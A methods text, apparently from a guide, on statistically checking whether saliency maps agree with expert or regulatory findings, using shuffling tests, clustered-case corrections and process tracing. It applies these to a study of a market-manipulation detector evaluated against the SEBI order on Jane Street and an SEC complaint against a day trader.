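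Someone with many cases and little time might ask a language model to judge whether each saliency map matches the ruling or expert finding. Arawjo warns against running statistics directly on such judgments. In one demonstration, a judge that agreed substantially with human raters produced a result that looked very significant but was false. The suggested remedy is to have people label a random subset, at least 15 items in Arawjo's package, and use their labels to estimate and correct the judge's bias.

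### The shuffling test

Maps can also match several findings because they highlight the same features in every case. The shuffling test checks whether the maps fit their own findings better than they fit the others. The evaluator scores every map against every finding, adds up the scores for the correct pairs, and computes the same total for every other way of assigning the findings to the maps. If the maps contain no information about the individual cases, the correct arrangement is no more likely than any other to have the highest total. The p-value is the share of all arrangements, including the correct one, whose total is at least as high as the correct one's.

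Suppose three rulings each name five columns, and the maps' top five overlap with them as follows:

| | Ruling A | Ruling B | Ruling C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Map A** | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| **Map B** | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| **Map C** | 3 | 3 | 4 |

All three maps pass the strict rule, but each would also pass it if paired with the ruling from either of the other two cases. When every map is paired with its own ruling, the maps and rulings share 12 columns in total. Three other arrangements pair one map with its own ruling and share 10 columns each, and the remaining two share 9 each. The average over all six arrangements is 10, or 3.33 columns per case. A random map would share 1.25 columns with a ruling on average, so the maps do 2.75 columns per case better than chance, but 2.08 of those columns do not depend on the particular case.

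The correct arrangement is the best of the six, so the p-value is 1/6. Three cases can never give a smaller p-value. With four cases there are 24 arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/24, or 4.2%. With five there are 120, and the smallest is 1/120, or 0.8%. Getting below the usual 5% threshold therefore requires at least four cases. Rulings that name identical columns make this harder, because swapping them changes nothing. If three of five rulings are identical, six arrangements always tie, and the smallest possible p-value is 6/120, or exactly 5%.

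One advantage of the test is that long findings don't make the p-value misleadingly small. A ruling that names half the columns overlaps well with almost any map, so it raises the total whichever map it is paired with. If every score is the sum of a number for the map and a number for the finding, all arrangements have the same total and the p-value is 1.

However, the shuffling test can underrate faithful maps. If every case of manipulation involves a distorted price, a faithful map of a good detector will highlight the price each time, but the test does not count this in the map's favor. To find out whether a feature highlighted in every case is related to manipulation, the evaluator also needs maps of ordinary trading days.

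### When several cases count as one

Twenty trading days by the same firm are not 20 independent cases, because the firm probably used the same tactic on most of them, the same investigators described them, and the evaluator translated that description into the same columns. If the saliency map matches on the first day, it will probably match on the others for the same reason, and any error in the translation will affect all 20 days. The 14 incident days with active features in Angdembay's study, for instance, came from only two workers. Running four saliency methods on one case also doesn't increase the number of cases.

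A common correction estimates how many independent cases a clustered sample is worth. With $n$ cases in clusters of $m$, and a correlation $\rho$ between cases in the same cluster, the effective number is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

Suppose the 20 days come from four firms, with five days each. If the correlation between days from the same firm is 0.5, the 20 days count as about seven independent cases. If it is 1, they count as four, and the lower limit on the match rate when every day matches is 40%, compared with 83% for 20 independent days. Kaur points out that the effective number is only approximate and shouldn't go into the Clopper-Pearson formula when it isn't a whole number.

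If every day matches, the results don't vary, so they can't show how strongly days from the same firm are correlated. The clustered standard error, which Bowyer and colleagues also tested, is again zero. They had better results with a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own success rate, but with only four clusters its answer must depend heavily on the starting assumptions. It is simpler to count each firm or investigation once. The evaluator should decide this before seeing the maps, because someone who already has 20 matches will be reluctant to count them as four.

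Published results often leave unclear what is being counted. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The company sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, but the card doesn't give the number of responses judged more harmful. A reader can therefore calculate an interval for prompts but not for responses, which are what users receive.

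Related cases can still be useful. If a firm changed its tactics from day to day and the regulator described the changes, the evaluator can shuffle the findings among that firm's cases. A low p-value would show that the map follows the changes, but only for that firm.

### What one case can do

Social scientists have argued for decades about what a single case can show. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research*, recalls that the psychologist Donald Campbell once dismissed single-case studies as having "almost no scientific value" but later became one of their strongest defenders. Much of the disagreement disappears once we distinguish the purposes a case can serve.

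One counterexample is enough to refute a universal claim. Sundararajan and colleagues used a one-input network to show that gradients can give no credit to a feature that determines the output. The example is conclusive because anyone can work out the right answer. Levy (2008), in *Case Studies*, says that a single case can refute a claim about necessary or sufficient conditions if measurement error is low. Measurement error is often not low when the reference is a ruling. If the reference features are wrong in a tenth of cases, even a perfect map has a 41% chance of at least one mismatch in five cases. Three or more mismatches would be much harder to attribute to reference errors, since they would occur less than 1% of the time.

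The type of claim determines which cases can refute it. Only a case of manipulation can refute the claim that the map marks the price whenever there is manipulation, so a regulator's orders against manipulators are a suitable test. However many there are, those orders can't test the converse claim, that there is manipulation whenever the map marks the price, because only a case without manipulation can refute it.

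A few cases can also expose a gross fault. If a classifier labels a picture of a Ferrari as a horse because someone pasted a source tag onto it, that one case proves the fault exists, though not how often it matters. A small sample is more likely to include a common fault than a rare one. If a fault affects half of all cases, five random cases have a 97% chance of including at least one example. The chance falls to 23% for a fault that affects one case in 20.

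A few cases can support an account of how the model works if it makes a prediction that would be surprising if a rival account were true. Political scientists call the detailed examination of evidence within one case process tracing. In *Understanding Process Tracing*, Collier (2011) describes four tests of such evidence, classified by whether passing is necessary for accepting a hypothesis, sufficient, both or neither. In a later addendum, Collier recommends newer work that treats these distinctions as matters of degree, which likelihood ratios express well.

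Suppose a detector flags a customer's photograph as fake, and the hypothesis is that it responded to traces left by the editing tool. The rival hypothesis is that it responded to the inserted object because the object is prominent. The probabilities in this table are invented for illustration:

| Test and prediction | Probability if it used editing traces | Probability if it used prominence | Ratio if passed | Ratio if failed |
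|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind: the map marks the inserted object | 80% | 60% | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Hoop: restoring the original pixels lowers the score | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Smoking gun: the map marks a plain patch of wall that the tool also altered | 20% | 1% | 20 | 0.8 |
| Doubly decisive: moving only the altered pixels of the wall to a genuine photograph gets it flagged | 95% | 2% | 48 | 0.05 |

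The first test, the usual comparison of a map with a finding, barely distinguishes the hypotheses. Passing the third is much stronger evidence, because nobody would expect a detector of prominent objects to react to a plain wall. A failure is weak evidence, since the tool may not have left strong traces there. The fourth is informative whether it passes or fails, but it requires an experiment on the model rather than a closer look at the map.

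Coppedge (2007), in *Case Studies Are for Intensive Testing and Theory Development, Not Extensive Testing*, argues that single cases are good for testing many predictions of a theory at once. If a theory's 20 predictions about a case all come true and its rival's 20 all fail, the theory is very probably the better explanation of that case. The predictions need to be reasonably independent. If five independent predictions come true, and each was twice as likely under the hypothesis as under its rival, the combined likelihood ratio is 32. Five remarks about the same saliency map may overlap so much that they provide little more evidence than one.

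Whether a result from one case extends to others is more controversial. Flyvbjerg argues that it can if the researcher chooses the case well. A coin and a feather fall at the same speed in a vacuum tube. Because they are extreme examples, nobody needed a large random sample of objects to conclude that weight doesn't matter. In the 1960s, sociologists who doubted that prosperity was dissolving the British working class studied Luton, a prosperous town where the theory was most likely to hold. They found a distinct working-class culture even there, which made the theory less credible everywhere else.

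An evaluator can choose matched cases by how easy the evidence is to detect. If a saliency method misses evidence that is large, isolated and known to drive the output, it will probably also miss evidence that is small and scattered. A match supports the method most when the feature is inconspicuous.

Coppedge objects that political science has no truly crucial cases, because outcomes have many causes and theories predict only tendencies. A single case can suggest a general claim, but only a large sample can test it. Rohlfing reports that Beach and Pedersen argue that choosing most-likely or least-likely cases makes no sense when the aim is to trace a mechanism.

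Part of Coppedge's objection doesn't apply to classifiers, since an evaluator can rerun a case with one feature changed, which nobody can do with Luton. But the result may still not extend to other cases. The coin and the feather are convincing because there is good reason to think one law governs all falling objects, and there is no comparable reason to think a network handles all its inputs the same way. Chapagai and colleagues found that, with the same network and saliency method, the relation between a map's concentration on the chest and a correct flag changed direction between hospitals.

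The purpose of the check should therefore decide how the evaluator picks the cases. Estimating a match rate requires random cases. Deliberately easy or hard cases are better for refuting a claim or testing a mechanism, and the evaluator should leave them out of the interval for the match rate. Levy adds that a case that helped to form a hypothesis can't also test it, which is a serious loss when there are few cases. An evaluator who uses two of five cases to settle the matching rule has three left for the test. If every case matches, the lower limit of the interval is then 29% instead of 48%.

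## Two enforcement actions taken through the check

Chen and Hybinette's study of market manipulation has more matched cases than most, with dates from an Indian regulator's order and a US complaint. The detector flagged all ten manipulation days that the regulator named in the test year, but a rule based only on the calendar might have flagged them just as well. SHAP gave the unconfirmed alerts almost the same profile as the named days, although nearly any alert would have had a similar profile.

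### The alleged conduct and where the cases stand

In the interim order that the National Stock Exchange of India circulated, the Securities and Exchange Board of India alleges that Jane Street manipulated the BANKNIFTY index on 18 days in 2023 and 2024. On 15 of them, the firm allegedly followed the pattern of 17 January 2024, propping up the index in the morning and profiting when it fell.

The Board calls the strategy on the other three days "extended marking the close". On the day they expire, BANKNIFTY options pay out according to average share prices in the last half hour of trading. On 10 July 2024, the firm allegedly sold about 28 billion rupees' worth of bank shares and futures in the last hour to push that average down, while holding a bearish options position about 16 times as large.

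The Board issued the order in July 2025 without first hearing the firm. Jane Street denies manipulation and describes its trades as conventional index arbitrage. Tiwari, in *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing*, reports that the Board's lawyer told an appeal tribunal in October 2026 that the case was still under investigation and that the order would "probably be vacated" if the firm could show that it hadn't manipulated the market. According to Mint's *Jane Street seeks Sebi-NSE correspondence in market manipulation case*, the exchange and the Board's own surveillance department each conducted a review in 2024 and reportedly found no evidence that the firm's trades had moved the index to benefit its options. Jane Street says the reviews covered 16 and 17 of the 27 months in the order.

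Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* reports that the tribunal reserved its decision on 21 October 2026. The decision concerns which documents Jane Street may see, not whether it manipulated the index.

In the more recent case, from the US, the SEC (2026) filed a complaint in a New York federal court on 20 April 2026, alleging that the day trader Harsh Patel manipulated more than 400 securities on over a thousand occasions between May 2021 and January 2024. Patel allegedly raised the price of a thinly traded stock by rapidly buying it, and suggested more demand by placing further buy orders that he never meant to be filled. He then allegedly sold everything within seconds or minutes and cancelled the remaining orders. The SEC is seeking a jury trial, repayment of more than $5 million in profits, and a penalty.

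Both documents contain allegations and not final rulings, so even a perfect match with them wouldn't show that the detector had found manipulation.

### The detector and the labels

For each minute and each option contract, the detector receives the option's price, its implied volatility and its Delta velocity. To calculate the velocity, Chen and Hybinette average the latest 15 values of Delta, written $\bar\Delta_t$, and measure how fast that average changes:

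$$v_t = \frac{|\bar\Delta_t - \bar\Delta_{t-1}|}{\text{minutes elapsed}}.$$

If the average moves from 0.40 to 0.43 in one minute, the velocity is 0.03. Forcing the index up and letting it fall back should produce two bursts of velocity. The autoencoder scores each row of data separately, and the detector flags a day if the share of badly reproduced rows exceeds a threshold.

Chen and Hybinette trained the autoencoder on data from 2022, set the thresholds on data from 2023, and tested it on 209 trading days in 2024. Eight of the named days are in 2023, and the other ten are among the test days. They fixed the thresholds before looking at any labels from 2024. The design is sound, but 2022 may have no named days only because the Board's examination started with January 2023. If anyone traded in the same way in 2022, the autoencoder learned to treat it as normal.

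The Board's choice of days matters more. It ranked trading days by Jane Street's profit on BANKNIFTY options, took the top 30, and kept the 19 on which options expired. It cut these to 17 after a minute-by-minute review, then added one day from its preliminary review. The labels therefore include only positives, and the Board states in its order that the firm's trading on other days remains to be investigated. The two expiry days that the Board dropped after its minute-by-minute review are the closest to examined negatives, but Chen and Hybinette do not use them separately.

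### Ten out of ten

The detector flagged 41 of the 209 test days, including all ten named ones. If it had picked 41 days at random, the probability of including all ten would have been

$$\frac{41}{209}\times\frac{40}{208}\times\cdots\times\frac{32}{200} \approx 3.2\times10^{-8},$$

or about 3 in 100 million. The detector clearly wasn't flagging days at random, but a random choice is an easy control to beat.

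A better control is to flag every expiry day, which requires no market data. All 18 named days were expiry days, and BANKNIFTY options expired about once a week for most of this period. This rule would have raised roughly 42 alerts in 209 trading days and caught all ten named days, which is nearly the same as the detector's result.

The detector may have learned something close to this rule. Chen and Hybinette note that Delta can move quickly near expiry without any manipulation, and an option's price also behaves differently in its last hours. They don't report how many of the 41 alerts fell on expiry days, and the strength of the result depends on that number. The table shows how often a detector choosing at random from an assumed 42 expiry days would include all ten named days.

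| Alerts on expiry days | Probability of including all ten named days |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.01% |
| 30 | 2% |
| 41 | 76% |

With 20 alerts on expiry days, the detector would have done something remarkable. With 41, it would have done nothing that a calendar couldn't.

Volatility is the other control. Chen and Hybinette don't report how well ranking days by the index's volatility would have worked, but they rank all 455 trading days in 2023 and 2024 by Delta velocity. The lowest-ranked of the 18 named days is 115th, so flagging the top 115 days, about a quarter of the total, would have caught all 18. The detector flagged a fifth of the test days to catch ten. The two results cover different periods, but the autoencoder seems to add little to a simple ranking.

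A ranking by volatility would probably have placed some of the named days high. On 17 January, for example, the index opened 3.2% below its previous close and then moved within a range of about 2.6%. Chen and Hybinette point out that a manipulator can choose volatile days as cover. The Board's method may also have favoured volatile days, since a trader's most profitable days in options are likely to be those with large moves. Among the 18 named days, profit and Delta velocity were only weakly related (rank correlation 0.33, not significant). But nearly all of them were among the 30 most profitable days, so the correlation is little evidence of how they differ from ordinary days.

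The most useful further test would rank only the expiry days, separately by the autoencoder's score, the index's volatility and Delta velocity, and compare how many named days each ranking puts near the top. If the autoencoder's ranking doesn't put the most there, its ten out of ten reflects the calendar and the size of the market's moves.

Even a successful result would apply to only one firm. If the days were an independent random sample, ten matches out of ten would give an exact lower confidence limit of 69%, but a single investigation selected them for profit and expiry. Testing whether the detector works more generally would require orders against other firms.

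### Comparing the attributions with the order

In the order's summary of the main strategy, the Board describes an index that rises and falls back, with put options becoming too cheap and call options too expensive. The option's price is the detector input that matches this description most directly, followed by Delta velocity. The Board does not mention implied volatility in the summary, although distorted option prices could change it.

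Averaged over all 41 alerts, the option's price received 40.5% of the attribution, implied volatility 39.0% and Delta velocity 20.5%. The table compares these shares with a flat map that gives each input a third. Enrichment is an input's share of the attribution divided by its share in the flat map.

| Inputs counted as named in the order | Share of attribution | Share in a flat map | Enrichment |
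|---|---|---|---|
| Delta velocity | 20.5% | 33.3% | 0.62 |
| Option price and Delta velocity | 61.0% | 66.7% | 0.92 |
| Option price | 40.5% | 33.3% | 1.22 |
| All three | 100% | 100% | 1 |

With the most natural choice of inputs, price and velocity, the SHAP values agree with the order slightly less than a flat map does. Counting only price gives a modest match, and counting all three inputs guarantees a match. With so few inputs, the result depends more on how the order is translated into inputs than on the detector.

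Delta velocity is meant to capture the signature of manipulation, yet it received the smallest share. This doesn't make the SHAP values wrong, because the inputs are closely related, and even exactly calculated values like these can credit one input for information it shares with another. A deletion test could check whether the detector relies on the signature, by replacing the Delta velocities on the ten days with typical values for an expiry day. If the detector still flagged those days, it wouldn't be relying on the signature.

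The sample of rows also limits what the attributions can show about a brief event. Chen and Hybinette explained 64 of the roughly 25,000 rows from each alert day, or about one in 400. On 17 January, the index's 600-point rise took eight minutes of a 375-minute session. If the 64 rows were spread evenly over that session, only one or two would fall in those eight minutes.

### The similarity of unconfirmed alerts

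Chen and Hybinette mainly use the explanations to support the idea that some of the 31 alerts on days the order doesn't name were for manipulation the Board hadn't listed, and that the detector's precision is therefore better than the measured 24%. They compared the attribution profile of each of the 31 days with the average profile of the named days and found a mean cosine similarity of 0.9894, where 1 means identical proportions.

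A similarity of 0.99 sounds almost perfect, but with three inputs whose scores can't be negative, even an uninformative profile scores high. Compared with the average alert, a flat profile scores

$$\frac{0.405+0.390+0.205}{\sqrt{3}\,\sqrt{0.405^2+0.390^2+0.205^2}} \approx 0.965.$$

A profile with all its attribution on Delta velocity, the least important input, would still score 0.34. The measure is also insensitive near the top of its range. A day could differ from the average alert only in Delta velocity's share of the attribution, with the rest divided in the usual proportions. It would score about 0.99 whether that share was 13% or 27%, although Delta velocity, the input meant to capture manipulation, would count twice as much in the second case.

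More importantly, there is nothing to compare the 0.9894 with, because Chen and Hybinette calculated SHAP values only for days with alerts, not for the other 168 test days. The detector flags a day because its inputs are unusual, so alerts with different causes may all share a similar mix of unusual inputs. The alerts on the two election-result days, for example, have an obvious innocent explanation.

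Chen and Hybinette acknowledge that a shared profile could characterise "extreme days in general rather than manipulation in particular", and they don't relabel any day. In their abstract they are less cautious, describing the low precision as consistent with incomplete labels "rather than detector failure", although the similarity is equally consistent with false alarms.

They also made a comparison closer to what is needed, pairing the ten named days with ten unlisted days of similar volatility, distance to expiry and weekday. The distribution of Delta velocity still differed, which is some evidence that the named days aren't just volatile expiry days. However, they drew the controls only from days without alerts. The detector uses Delta velocity, so days it didn't flag will tend to have less unusual velocities, and this choice of controls could have produced at least part of the difference.

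Settling this would require calculating SHAP values for every expiry day in the test year, flagged or not, and matching each named day with unnamed days of similar volatility. If the unconfirmed alerts resembled the named days more than the other matched days did, the profile would carry some information about manipulation. It would be better to compare the size of each contribution as well as the proportions, because cosine similarity ignores size.

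### Whether the second strategy is harder to detect

Some of the study's other results involve predictions that could more easily have failed. If the detectors respond to a rapid rise and reversal, they should struggle with days on which the firm allegedly sold steadily into the close. Chen and Hybinette tested seven models, which together missed a named day nine times:

| Test day | Alleged strategy | Models that missed it, out of seven |
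|---|---|---|
| 10 July | Marking the close | 3 |
| 8 May | Marking the close | 2 |
| 3 July | Rise and reversal | 2 |
| 6 March | Rise and reversal | 1 |
| 19 June | Rise and reversal | 1 |
| The other five days | Rise and reversal | 0 |

The two marking-the-close days account for five of the nine misses. Only two of the 45 possible pairs of the ten days cover five or more misses, so a random pair would do so 4.4% of the time. In the velocity ranking, the two weakest of the 18 named days are also both marking-the-close days, which would happen by chance 2% of the time (3 of 153 possible pairs).

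This is moderate evidence for the prediction. The two results overlap because both include 10 July, and several of the models are variants of one another. Chen and Hybinette also don't say they predicted the pattern before seeing the errors.

The plain autoencoder, the only model with SHAP values, caught both marking-the-close days, but what it reacted to on 10 July is unclear. The Board describes a sharp fall in the index in the last 45 to 60 minutes, but a table in its order shows index futures at 52,283 when the firm began selling in the last hour and at 52,312 when it stopped. Chen and Hybinette also describe the index as nearly flat in that hour. Selling can hold a price down without making it fall, but only records of who traded would reveal that, and the detector doesn't have them.

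Chen and Hybinette suggest that the firm's existing positions and its late trading still disturbed the inputs. Expiry seems a simpler explanation. The detector scores every minute, so its scores could help decide between the two. If the high scores on 10 July began around 2:30 pm, when the alleged selling started, and other expiry days showed no such change, the alert would probably be related to the conduct. If the high scores were spread over the whole day, the alert would match the order only because 10 July was an expiry day.

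Jane Street disputes the category of extended marking the close. In *Jane Street to SAT*, Tiwari reports its lawyer's argument that the category entered the case after the Board's preliminary report, and that the Board can't "pick and choose" the time periods afterwards. If the tribunal or a later ruling rejected the category, the prediction would lose its basis. Still, the Board classified the days without seeing this detector's errors, so the pattern in the errors can't have come from the labelling.

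### Whether the score peaks in the alleged window

The US complaint can be used to test timing, but not the autoencoder or its SHAP values. Shares have no Delta or implied volatility, so Chen and Hybinette wrote a new score by hand. The score is high when a share's price rises over ten minutes and falls back within five, and it gives more weight to moves with heavy trading. They applied it to AeroCentury (ACY) and Arqit Quantum (ARQQ), two stocks for which the SEC describes an episode in detail.

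An attachment to the complaint lists 17 days of alleged manipulation for each stock. It omits the SEC's worked example for ACY, 13 May 2021, because it covers only trading from 25 May onwards, when a broker warned Patel. Adding 13 May brings the total to the 35 in the study. An evaluator who used only the list would have counted 13 May as normal, even though the SEC used it as an example of manipulation.

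The score separated alleged days from other days fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.91 for ARQQ (95% interval 0.84 to 0.97) and 0.81 for ACY (0.73 to 0.87). The speed of price changes alone did hardly better than chance. This comparison with a simple alternative makes the evidence stronger than the Indian result. The score is less useful for describing what the Indian detector relies on, because that detector uses different inputs and a different calculation.

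The timing test, which is much like the pointing game for images, checks whether the day's highest score falls within the period of alleged manipulation. A US trading session lasts 390 minutes.

| Stock and day | Alleged window | Share of the session | Peak inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARQQ, 8 October 2021 | 1:11 to 2:35 pm | 22% | Yes, at 2:33 pm |
| ACY, 13 May 2021 | 2:45 to 2:56 pm | 3% | No |

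A randomly chosen minute would fall inside the ARQQ window 22% of the time, and random minutes would produce at least one hit on the two days 24% of the time, so one success out of two is weak evidence. The chance level for ARQQ may be higher than 22%, because the stock didn't trade in every minute and Patel's alleged trades made up over 31% of the volume in the window. A minute with trading was therefore probably more likely than a random minute to fall inside it.

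The ARQQ peak is more impressive when judged by its exact minute. According to the SEC, Patel began selling at about 2:33 pm, and the highest bid fell from $18.45 to $17.50 within 90 seconds. A randomly chosen minute would match the start of the selling only about 0.3% of the time. But Chen and Hybinette don't mention specifying this stricter test in advance, and a score designed to find sharp reversals would react to a 5% fall whoever caused it. A simpler rule that picks the start of the day's steepest fall might have chosen the same minute.

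The failure on ACY is surprising because that episode fits the score's design better than ARQQ does. Patel allegedly bought ACY for 11 minutes and sold everything within ten seconds, while the buying in ARQQ lasted 82 minutes. Chen and Hybinette explain that ACY was part of a rally among popular stocks that spring, which produced similar shapes without manipulation. Their explanation is plausible, but it means the shape alone doesn't identify manipulation.

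More episodes would settle the question, but the attachment gives only dates, so finding the times would require the trading records. With 20 episodes that each filled 22% of a session, randomly chosen minutes would produce four or five hits on average, with less than a 2% chance of nine or more. The evaluator should also run the steepest-fall rule on these episodes, because if the explanations score better than random minutes but no better than that rule, they have picked out price drops rather than manipulation.
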